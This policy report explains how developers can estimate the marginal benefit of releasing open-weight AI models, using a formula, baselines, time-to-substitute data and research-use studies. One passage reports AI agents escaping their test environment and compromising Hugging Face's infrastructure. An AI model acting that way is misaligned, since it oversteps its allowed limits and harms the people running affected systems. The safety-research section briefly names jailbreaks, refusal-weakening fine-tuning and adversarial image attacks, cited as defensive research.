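# Measuring the benefits of open-weight AI models and weighing them in release decisions

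## What an open-weight release is and what would count as its benefit

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. According to *AI openness*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models in 2025. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other people build applications.)

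After training a model, a developer can publish the weights, keep them on its own servers and offer the model as a service, give access to a few users and widen it in steps, or hold the model back altogether. Offering the model as a service lets the developer watch for misuse and cut off the customers responsible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that publication is the one choice the developer cannot undo.

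The decision therefore requires comparing what people would gain from having the weights, beyond what they would have had anyway, with the harm that the weights would add. Researchers have worked extensively on measuring harm, for example by testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Tests of a release's benefits are much rarer, and a developer who wanted to build one would first have to identify which benefits come from the weights themselves.

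### What a developer can release

Most developers who publish a model's weights keep the training code and data to themselves. For this reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers "open-weight" to the more popular "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more than published weights in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. They must also get the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices, list the research models OLMo and Pythia among the examples of open-source AI, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the commercial models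 that do not comply.

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service or a host it has approved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes closed models offered through chat applications, through programming interfaces (APIs) that let other software send requests to the model, and through interfaces that also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on new data to change the model's behavior.

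A staged release falls between a plain service and full publication. The developer gives a few users access first and widens it in steps, possibly ending with published weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019 and reported no evidence of misuse during that period (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). GLM-5.3, the example Tse and colleagues use, was instead released to a widening audience. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then broader access and an API followed, and the weights came last, once the safety evaluations were complete.

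The other arrangement is structured access, in which the developer gives vetted users extra access under set conditions without publishing the weights. The security partners had something like this in the first step of the GLM-5.3 release. Sending the weights to approved people is much less secure. Meta tried it in 2023 with the first LLaMA models, which researchers could download after accepting a non-commercial licence, and the weights soon leaked.

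### Five properties and what each is good for

Kapoor and colleagues describe five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Open-weight models are more widely accessible, since anyone can obtain the weights, although running them still takes hardware and skill. Users can also customise them more, by fine-tuning them, compressing them or removing parts in ways that a provider's fine-tuning service would not permit. They can run the models on their own machines, without sending sensitive data elsewhere. The developer cannot recall the models once they are released, and cannot monitor their use, because by default it does not see what people do with their copies.

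Kapoor and colleagues attribute most of the benefits to access, customisability and the ability to run models locally. All three support innovation, since a bank or a hospital can fine-tune a model on its own confidential records. Scientific research needs access and customisability. One team they cite wanted to simulate how people behave online, including toxic speech, and most closed models would have suppressed the outputs it was studying. Access and customisability also let people other than the original developer decide what model behaviour is acceptable.

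Competition depends mainly on access, because building a comparable model from scratch is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series cost around $6 million (3.3 million hours of chip time at early 2024 cloud prices), and the leading models now cost hundreds of millions to develop. Customisability also helps, because thousands of applications built on one unmodified model tend to fail together, and varied versions make that less likely.

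Kapoor and colleagues reasonably treat the inability to recall or monitor open-weight models mostly as a source of risk, but it also has benefits. Companies regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can rerun the experiments that used them, whereas a downloaded model stays as it was. The lack of monitoring gives users privacy. It also has drawbacks, even for people with no interest in misuse, because developers of open-weight models generally lack the feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their products. They also lack records of who benefited and how, which makes the benefits harder to measure.

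Identifying which property of an open-weight release produces a benefit shows whether a less drastic option would have delivered it. Fine-tuning is already available for some closed models, so a customised customer-service assistant may not need published weights. A clinic that is not allowed to send patient files to a third party needs a model it can run itself. *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, describes a harder case from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face could not scope and mitigate the incident with closed models from American laboratories, and turned to a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse and contain it. How strongly this case supports publishing weights depends on why the closed models failed. If their safeguards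 refused requests that looked like hacking, providers could fix much of the problem by exempting vetted defenders, which is structured access. If the defenders could not risk sending the data outside, only a model on their own machines would have worked.

### Which benefits need more than the weights

Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open-weight release into four categories: transparency and oversight, AI research, adoption and innovation, and the diffusion of power and sharing of benefits. The table pairs these with the five properties and with what a release of weights alone leaves out. The pairing with properties extends the reasoning of Kapoor and colleagues and is not part of Tse and colleagues' framework.

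| Category | Properties it relies on | What the weights alone allow | What needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and oversight | Access, customisability | Outside audits for bugs and biases; attacks simulated with the tools a real adversary would use | Documentation and training data, to learn where the data came from and how the developer built the model |
| AI research | Access, customisability, no recall | Study of the model's internal workings; reruns of earlier experiments; new work built on the model | Training data and code, to repeat the training or trace a bias to its origin |
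| Adoption and innovation | Customisability, local running, no monitoring | Private and offline use; versions for neglected languages and specialised jobs; tools for cyber defence | Usually hardware and skill rather than data |
| Diffusion of power | Access, customisability | More firms able to build products; communities able to adapt a model to their needs | Affordable computing power, training and, for anyone building a rival model, data and code |

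Research is the benefit that developers can most easily overstate. Weights are enough for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal components produce its behaviour. But checking whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data requires the data too. Outsiders who have only the weights also can't easily tell whether the training set included benchmark questions, which would inflate the model's scores. Tse and colleagues concede that no one can reproduce the full training process from the weights alone. A developer who publishes only weights should claim the benefit of work done on the model, but little of the benefit of learning how to make one.

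Open models may spread power only partly. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to increase competition among firms that build applications, but not in the concentrated upstream markets for chips and computing. A free download is also of little use to someone who cannot run the model. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares two hypothetical models. One is open-weight and has a permissive licence, but its documentation is poor and its ability outside English is limited. The other is closed, but it comes from a transparently governed charity that gives users in low-income countries extensive free support. The closed model would clearly do more to widen access.

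### Capability, use and outcome

A developer that says its model will improve health care could offer three kinds of evidence. Capability evidence is test scores showing what the model can do, such as a pass on a medical licensing exam. Use evidence is data on who uses the model and for what. Outcome evidence is data on what changed because people used it, such as discoveries made, patients helped or hours saved. Only outcome evidence measures benefit directly, and it is the scarcest and slowest to collect.

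They can be far apart, as Bean, Payne and colleagues showed in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). This was an uplift study, meaning that it compared people who had a model with people who did not, on the same task. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had the help of one of three language models, including Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

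When the researchers gave Llama 3 the full scenarios directly, its answers included at least one relevant condition in 99.2% of cases. When participants described the problem to it themselves, a relevant condition came up in only 67.0% of the conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. Participants using any of the three models named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do next.

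The study used invented cases and measured people's decisions, not their health, and newer models may be better at getting people to mention symptoms they leave out. Still, the researchers found that scores on matched exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the models. Usage figures would also have been misleading. Surveys that Bean and colleagues cite find that one in six American adults asks chatbots for health information at least monthly, which a developer could easily present as proof of benefit.

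Timing makes a release decision harder still, because developers can gather capability evidence before release, but data on the new model's use does not exist until afterward. Outcome evidence is available early only if somebody pays for a trial like this one. Developers can look at what happened after earlier releases, but those records are thin, as the lack of monitoring implies.

### Marginal benefit and the shortage of measures

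In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment brought together people from AI companies, universities and civil society who had disagreed, at times bitterly, about open models. The resulting paper, published that July with 18 authors, sets out seven points of agreement. They agreed that open and closed models both have a legitimate place, though some future models may warrant tighter release. Openness is a spectrum, and publishing weights is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for its benefits. Publication tends to increase a model's potential for both good and harm, though not always equally. They knew of no compelling evidence, as of mid-2024, that a major company had released an open model it clearly should not have, and they called that judgement tentative. Release decisions involve value judgements, so developers owe the public consistent and transparent reasons. Open models are not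 the same as open-source software.

The remaining point of agreement, and the most important for measurement, is that release decisions should depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits. These are the expected harm and the benefit that a release adds beyond a baseline, which is what people would have used, and what would have happened, without the release. The choice of baseline can change the answer completely, and Bateman and colleagues left it to further research. They also noted that many benefits and harms did not yet have standardised metrics, and that the evidence on whether open release helps low-income countries take part in AI innovation remained anecdotal.

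Since then, danger has received more attention than benefit. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and compared it with models already available. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports that on four outside evaluations taken together, this version performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o3 and better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528. This comparison measures marginal capability for harm against named baselines. A matching test of benefit would fine-tune the model for something useful, such as drafting medical notes in a language that commercial products neglect, and compare the result with the best tool those clinicians already had. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reviewed the documents that companies publish with major models and found that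 about half the evaluations measured general capabilities and the other half dangerous ones. It found no comparable benchmarks for the specific things that would make people safer.

Developers do not always run the tests available to them. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria for evaluating such models properly. One family met all four, and most met none. Risk evaluation does at least have such criteria. Kapoor and colleagues developed a six-step procedure for assessing the misuse risk of open models, but said that it offered no way to weigh that risk against the benefits. They described the size of the economic benefits as "largely undocumented".

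Governments have begun to study the benefits of openness, but separately from the risks. In 2026 the OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper for the G7 group of large economies, examined effects on economic outcomes, innovation and national AI industries. The G7 cited the paper that May in a statement on AI openness. The paper leaves the risks of openness to future research, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

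## Estimating what a release adds: the baseline and the time to a substitute

To estimate a release's marginal benefit, a developer lists the groups of people who would use the model and finds the best alternative each group would have had without it. The developer then works out how much more the new model is worth to one user each month, multiplies by the number of users who would adopt it, and stops counting when another model would have given them the same thing anyway. As a formula:

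B = Σᵢ Nᵢ × (Vᵢ − Aᵢ) × Tᵢ

B is the marginal benefit, and Σᵢ means doing the calculation for each group i and adding the results. N is the number of adopters in the group, meaning users who would run the model, usually far fewer than the number who could. V is the value one adopter gets from the model in a month, minus running costs. A is the value the same adopter would have got from the best alternative in a month, minus its running costs. T is the time to a substitute, in months.

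V and A can be in staff hours, dollars or patients correctly treated, as long as the whole calculation uses one unit. Multiplying by T assumes that the gap between V and A stays constant. If the alternative improves during that time, the developer should calculate the gain separately for each month. Even if a hospital needs four months to install the new model, it would presumably need about as long to install the substitute, so the release still puts it T months ahead.

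### Choosing the baseline

*An Approach to Analysis of Marginal Risks and Benefits*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines marginal benefits as those that widely available weights add compared with closed models or other technologies. This definition suited NTIA's purpose, which was to advise the president on open weights in general. It is too generous for a single release, because its baseline leaves out the open-weight models that people already have.

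Comparing the new model with no AI at all gives the largest estimate of its benefit. That baseline is right only for people who would otherwise have used no AI, and even they usually turn to something else. The control group in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, for example, could search the internet.

For someone with a good internet connection and no confidential data, the best alternative to an open-weight model is usually a closed service. How much the open-weight model adds then depends on how the user weighs cost against accuracy. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared models' error rates on a set of hard science questions with the cost of running them. As of November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle cost, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates. A user who needs the most accurate answers would therefore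 gain little from most open-weight releases.

The baseline also depends on the developer's plans. If the company would otherwise sell the model as a service, it should compare publishing the weights with selling that service. Customers with internet access would then gain only what the weights add, such as privacy or the freedom to modify the model. If the company would otherwise withhold the model, it should compare publication with other companies' services, and the gain may be larger.

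An earlier open-weight model is the natural baseline for people who already run one and for people who would have adopted one without the new release. If a hospital would have adopted a suitable model next month that is already free to download, that model belongs in its baseline.

Structured access matters most for researchers and security testers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered approach in which developers restrict or withhold the more dangerous models and open them only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. A laboratory that would have passed the vetting for structured access gains from publication only what the access conditions ruled out, such as sharing a modified version with colleagues elsewhere. People who would have failed it, perhaps because they are students or work for a small firm abroad, gain much more.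 A developer can't know how many such people there are without checking who applied and whom it turned away.

### Users with no closed alternative

Some users may be unable to use a closed service at all, such as hospitals with confidential records, or ships and rural clinics without a reliable internet connection. Others need to change the model more than a provider's fine-tuning service allows, and Kapoor and colleagues add that these services tend to cost more than modifying the weights directly.

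Developers should check these claims case by case. A closed model may be available through an approved host that satisfies the hospital's regulator, which would give the hospital a closed alternative.

Users who must run models locally can't run every open-weight model either. A September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at about 4.4 months, but only for models running in data centres (covered in Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, needs 64 or more of these processors in the configuration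 Mozilla lists. A hospital with one server could download Kimi K3 but not run it, so the hospital doesn't count in N for that release.

### Measuring the gap between open and closed models

Forecasts of the time to a substitute usually start from how far open-weight models have trailed closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, a language-model engineer, measured this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises it in Japanese. For each major open-weight model since May 2024, he looked back from the date its weights came out to find the publicly available closed model that had already scored as high. He used one fixed version of an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, because the company often changes its main index and scores from different versions aren't comparable.

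When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it was 64 days behind the closed model that matched it. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released in December, was 175 days behind. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the closed model that matched it was 93 days old.

The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found the previous October.

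The lag is longer in some fields. In *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a somewhat smaller gap that July. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

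The estimated gap depends as much on the test as on the field. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. Public questions may have been in the models' training data, so the longer gap is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Estimates for a single model can differ even more. Raschka estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind a closed model, but TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported, citing a late-2024 Epoch study, that the same model had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The two estimates use different tests and compare the model with different closed models.

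### From the gap to a forecast

A developer can roughly forecast when another open-weight model will match its new one by taking the usual lag between closed and open-weight models and subtracting the age of the closed model that the new model matches. Epoch puts the average lag at four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old, so another open-weight model should match it about two months later. If the closed model is already older than the usual lag, a substitute probably exists.

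The lag in this calculation should exclude the developer's own releases. If one company has usually been the first to release open-weight models at each new capability level, the others take longer to get there, and without that company users would wait longer than the published average lag.

Extrapolating the lag itself is risky. In mid-2026 Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, by Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The estimates that organisations submitted for NTIA's 2024 report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, already ranged from about six months to a year and a half. Meta told the agency that no general estimate was possible. The research group EleutherAI pointed out that open-weight models depend on funding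 that a few wealthy people could withdraw. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, made the most practical suggestion, which was to ask developers directly about their models and release plans, though it doubted that they would answer.

Giving a range for when a substitute will appear is therefore more honest than giving a single date. If the monthly gain is steady, the developer can use the probability-weighted average wait. For example, an even chance of three or nine months gives the same expected benefit as a certain wait of six months.

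### The next open-weight model

A hospital that must run its models locally cannot switch to a better closed service, so it has to wait for another open-weight model that fits its machines. The gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier helps predict when one will arrive, but the dates of past open-weight releases measure the wait directly. The table lists these waits, calculated from release dates and scores published by Epoch AI.

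| Open-weight model | Released | Epoch score | Next open-weight model to score as high | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | Qwen3-235B, July version | 58 days |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 129 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | Qwen3-235B, already out | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 57 days |
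| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | Kimi K2.6 | 83 days |

The waits in the table run from two to four months, except that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a substitute before it came out. Any open-weight model missing from the table could only shorten these waits. The gpt-oss-120b result is uncertain, because Epoch's margin of error for the model includes the score of Qwen3-235B. It also holds only for general ability. OpenAI's comparison in biology ranked a specially trained gpt-oss above the May version of DeepSeek-R1, while Epoch's index ranks the ordinary gpt-oss slightly below it.

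Some users also can't accept the nearest substitute. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports conversations with several people whose organisations could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. Every substitute in the table is Chinese. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was almost three months further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so these organisations may wait considerably longer for a substitute they can use. The formula therefore gives each group its own T.

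Open-weight releases now come so often that few add much general ability. By mid-2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* had tracked 324 open-weight models, of which only 23 had beaten every earlier one on the Artificial Analysis index. The other 301 could still be worth having because they were smaller, had a better licence or were better at a particular job, but a developer would have to show that. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported in April that the three leading open-weight models had come out in the same week, with scores of 54, 54 and 52. If any one of their developers had held back its model, most users would have lost very little. A crowded field reduces N as well as T. According to the newsletter Interconnects, far more companies compete in open-weight models than in closed ones, and users concentrate on a few of them.

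A substitute also reduces the risk added by any one release, because people who want to misuse the model can use the substitute instead. If a developer argues that its model is harmless because others will soon publish an equal one, it can't consistently claim two years of benefits from the release.

### A worked example

Suppose 400 hospitals can run AI models only on their own machines, and a new open-weight model would save each of them 1,000 staff hours a month. Without the release, 300 of the hospitals would use an older open-weight model that saves each of them 700 hours a month, and the other 100 would use no model.

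| What the hospitals would otherwise use | Hospitals | Extra hours saved per hospital each month | Extra hours saved by the group each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older open-weight model | 300 | 300 | 90,000 |
| Nothing | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 400 | | 190,000 |

If a substitute is due in six months, the release saves 1.14 million hours, worth $114 million at $100 an hour. A developer that counted all use of its model over two years would get 9.6 million hours, or $960 million, which is over eight times as much. Ignoring the older model multiplies the estimate by about 2.1, and counting 24 months instead of six multiplies it by four.

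Each month of waiting for a substitute adds $19 million to the benefit, so a substitute that arrived after three months would cut the benefit to $57 million. Suppose that 50 of the hospitals with the older model are not allowed to use the expected substitute because it is Chinese, and must wait a year for another. They would each save an extra 300 hours a month for six more months, which adds $9 million.

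The 100 hospitals that would otherwise use nothing account for more than half of the benefit, and their share is the least certain. They could already download a model that saves 700 hours a month but have not. If the older model works badly in their language, they may well adopt the new one. If they have no one to install a model, they won't adopt the new one either, and the benefit falls to $54 million. The developer should find out which is true before relying on the larger estimate.

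### Common errors

A developer may count the same gain twice within one estimate, for example by adding the staff hours saved to the fall in the hospital's wage bill. Developers of different models can also count the same gain. In the example, the older model's developer could claim the 700 hours a month it saves in each of 300 hospitals. If the new model's developer then claims the full 1,000 hours per hospital, both totals include the same 210,000 hours a month.

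Suppose two developers publish equally good models for these hospitals on the same day, and the next substitute is six months away. Each release adds nothing given the other, but together they add $114 million. If each developer ignored the other's release, their estimates would total $228 million, twice the actual benefit. A developer deciding about its own model should take the other release as given. A government deciding whether to restrict all such releases should compare a world with both models to a world with neither, and should assume a wait longer than six months, because the restriction would also delay the substitute.

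Estimates also tend to leave out running costs. Downloading the weights is free, but Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes that an organisation running a model itself has to handle infrastructure, security, software updates and compliance. Suppose this work costs each hospital the equivalent of 200 staff hours a month, whichever model it runs. The gain for the 300 hospitals with the older model doesn't change, because they would have paid this anyway. The other 100 each gain 800 hours a month instead of 1,000, and the total over six months falls from $114 million to $102 million. If the new model also needed a bigger server that cost $30,000 a month more, the 300 hospitals would gain nothing by switching.

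Another mistake is to credit one release with a trend. Özcan and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub grew by 98% in 2024, to nearly 150,000. They treat this as a sign of possible benefit, but acknowledge that specific studies of the economic impact are limited. Much of the growth in projects would have happened without any particular model. The alternatives to a release also improve, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

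In the hospital example, suppose better software increases the older model's monthly savings by another 50 hours each month, starting in the second month. The new model's advantage in each of those 300 hospitals shrinks from 300 hours in the first month to 50 in the sixth. Over the six months, the release is worth $91.5 million, about a fifth less than if the older model had not improved.

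## Measuring the benefit to science

To apply the formula for marginal benefit to science, a developer needs a unit for V and A. Staff hours are a poorer unit here than in the hospital example because an hour saved on formatting references is worth much less than an hour saved on the step that was holding up a discovery, and it can take years to learn which step that was. Evaluators therefore rely on test scores, counts of papers that used a model, comparisons of research before and after a release, and randomised trials.

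### Benchmarks of scientific skill

Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a method for testing language models as research assistants. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) divides research into seven tasks, such as searching the literature, designing experiments and analysing data, and combines four types of test. Multiple-choice questions quickly check how much a model knows. Open-response questions require a full answer or working code. They test reasoning better but are harder to grade. In lab-style experiments, scientists use a model for tasks from across the research process under controlled conditions. Field-style experiments analyse large numbers of everyday exchanges between scientists and models.

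A developer can run the first three classes before release. Field-style experiments need records of what scientists typed. The developer of an open-weight model could collect these records in the early steps of a staged release, with the scientists' consent.

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to measure more closely how useful models are in practice, without paying for a trial. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes its test, in which a model writes complete instructions for a project that would take an expert several hours to plan. One such project is to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants through pollen. A second language model grades the plan from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by experts, and a plan that scores at least 5 counts as feasible.

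The automatic grader rated 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible. When two human experts checked a small sample of these "feasible" plans, they lowered the grades of more than 70%. Many of the plans proposed a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant) where the rubric required a specific one, and the automatic grader had accepted this. A developer that uses automatic grading should therefore have experts regrade a sample and publish both results. Even a good plan may not help much in the lab, where much of the work is finding out why an experiment failed.

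Closed models mostly did best on the hard science questions in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, so the benefit of open weights to science depends mainly on what scientists can do with the weights that they can't do through a hosted service. Benchmarks usually test the model as the developer built it, so they don't measure this.

### Counting the papers that use a model

Published papers show what scientists did, but they often cite models that the scientists never used. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, classified 1.4 million citations of foundation models in 522,248 papers by whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. Counting every citation as use overstated use by 160% over five years, so 100 papers that used a model would look like 260.

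One study found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open-weight. Scientists customised the model in 40% of cases where they adopted an open one, compared with 18% for closed ones. Vision models, which analyse images, made up 62% of all use, and even in 2024 nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters. The developer of a large language model therefore can't assume that scientists would adopt it as widely.

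*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Among the 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight family, and half of those used Alibaba's Qwen. Among papers that used several families, usually to compare them, 87.2% included an open-weight one.

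Whether a paper used several model families or relied on one matters when a developer estimates the value of a single release. Among papers from 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 1,868 that used several families but only 105 that relied on it alone. Most of the papers that used several families would probably have gone ahead without gpt-oss, with one fewer model in the results.

Dunivin also found that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, after allowing for field and date. They benefited much more if they could not get a closed service at all than if they chose Qwen because it was cheaper than a closed service.

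Paper counts can also overstate how long a model's benefit lasts. Trišović and colleagues found that scientists typically use models that are at least three years old when the paper comes out. A model released today could still be used in new papers in 2030, long after a substitute appeared, so most of those papers shouldn't count towards its benefit. Papers that need that specific model, for example to check an earlier result, should still count.

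### What researchers do with the weights

The most detailed study of why researchers need weights is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Miller and colleagues searched for papers that named any of eight families of open-weight language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family, about 550 in all, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found 137 that used them.

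They identified eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with the weights, two mostly require them, and prompting (sending a model inputs and studying its outputs) doesn't require them. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways.

| Use | What researchers do | Needs the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or field with new data | Mostly | 67% |
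| Examination | Study a model's parameters and internal processes | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink a model so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Change a model in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Broaden a model's general knowledge with large amounts of text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merge models, or join one that handles text to one that handles images | Yes | 8% |
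| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how models run on different machines | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the outputs | No | Not counted |

Almost all the papers that used closed models relied on prompting alone. Miller and colleagues had to search specifically for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight.

Fine-tuning is the clearest example of how this research can help other sciences. Researchers at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open-weight models on it. One of the fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks, although both closed models were much stronger in general. A developer could run a similar test before release by fine-tuning its model on data from a few fields and comparing the result with the best closed model.

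Whether a use needs weights depends on what closed developers offer at the time. Miller and colleagues judged fine-tuning papers against OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which by June 2025 let users adjust only a few settings and accepted at most 512 megabytes of data, down from a gigabyte when they began. If closed developers had looser limits, more of the work in the 258 papers could have been done without weights. Miller and colleagues think the companies are unlikely to loosen them, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

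However, the table may understate the value of weights for prompting. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that what researchers can conclude from an experiment often depends on information available only for open-weight models. For example, Miller and colleagues describe a team that tested ChatGPT's mathematical ability through its website and couldn't find out exactly which version it was testing.

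Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted open-weight models, so their 258 papers are not a sample of all research with these models, and 67% is not the share of that research that involves fine-tuning. The papers date from 2019 to 2024 and come mostly from computer science, so they are better evidence about research on AI than about research that uses AI in chemistry or medicine. Miller and colleagues used citations as a proxy for importance, which they acknowledge is imperfect.

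The study's most important limitation for a release decision is that it can't show what the researchers would have done if a particular model had stayed closed. Mistral's models account for 66 of the 258 papers, but Llama 2 came out three months before them, and many of those researchers could presumably have used it. The study is good evidence that research benefits from having some capable open-weight models, but much weaker evidence about the value of releasing another.

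### Research on AI safety and interpretability

Safety research depends on weights more than most fields do, because researchers often need to look inside a model or change it. With the weights, they can record the model's internal activity while it produces an answer, alter one part and see what changes, whereas an ordinary service shows them only the answers.

Miller and colleagues describe several examples. One team edited a model's layers individually and found that even a small change to a particular layer could make the model give harmful answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Another used its knowledge of a model's internals to craft images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time, exposing a weakness in systems that accept images from strangers. A team in Singapore found several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to safety,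 and made the models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) by editing those layers.

Some safety research can be done without access to a model's weights. One team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to show that training on a handful of adversarial examples could weaken GPT-3.5's refusals. Another team estimated how confident closed models were in their answers by prompting them repeatedly, and this method did not perform significantly worse than methods with full access to a model's internals.

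Safety researchers could develop many of their techniques on GPT-2, but they can study the behaviour of advanced systems only in advanced models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. A second release with the same features would add little, so a developer that says its model benefits safety research should name something researchers could study in it but not in earlier open-weight models, such as the effects of a new training method.

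Developers should count only some of the safety research on open-weight models as a benefit. Casper and colleagues set out 16 open problems, several of which concern how to stop people from removing a published model's safeguards. Research on these problems is valuable, but much of it addresses a danger that publishing weights creates. Developers would still have to weigh the remaining benefit against misuse of the same weights.

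A developer could provide part of the benefit through structured access, by letting vetted researchers examine and modify a model on the developer's secure computers. The researchers would then need the developer's permission, including for work that might embarrass it.

### What AlphaFold changed

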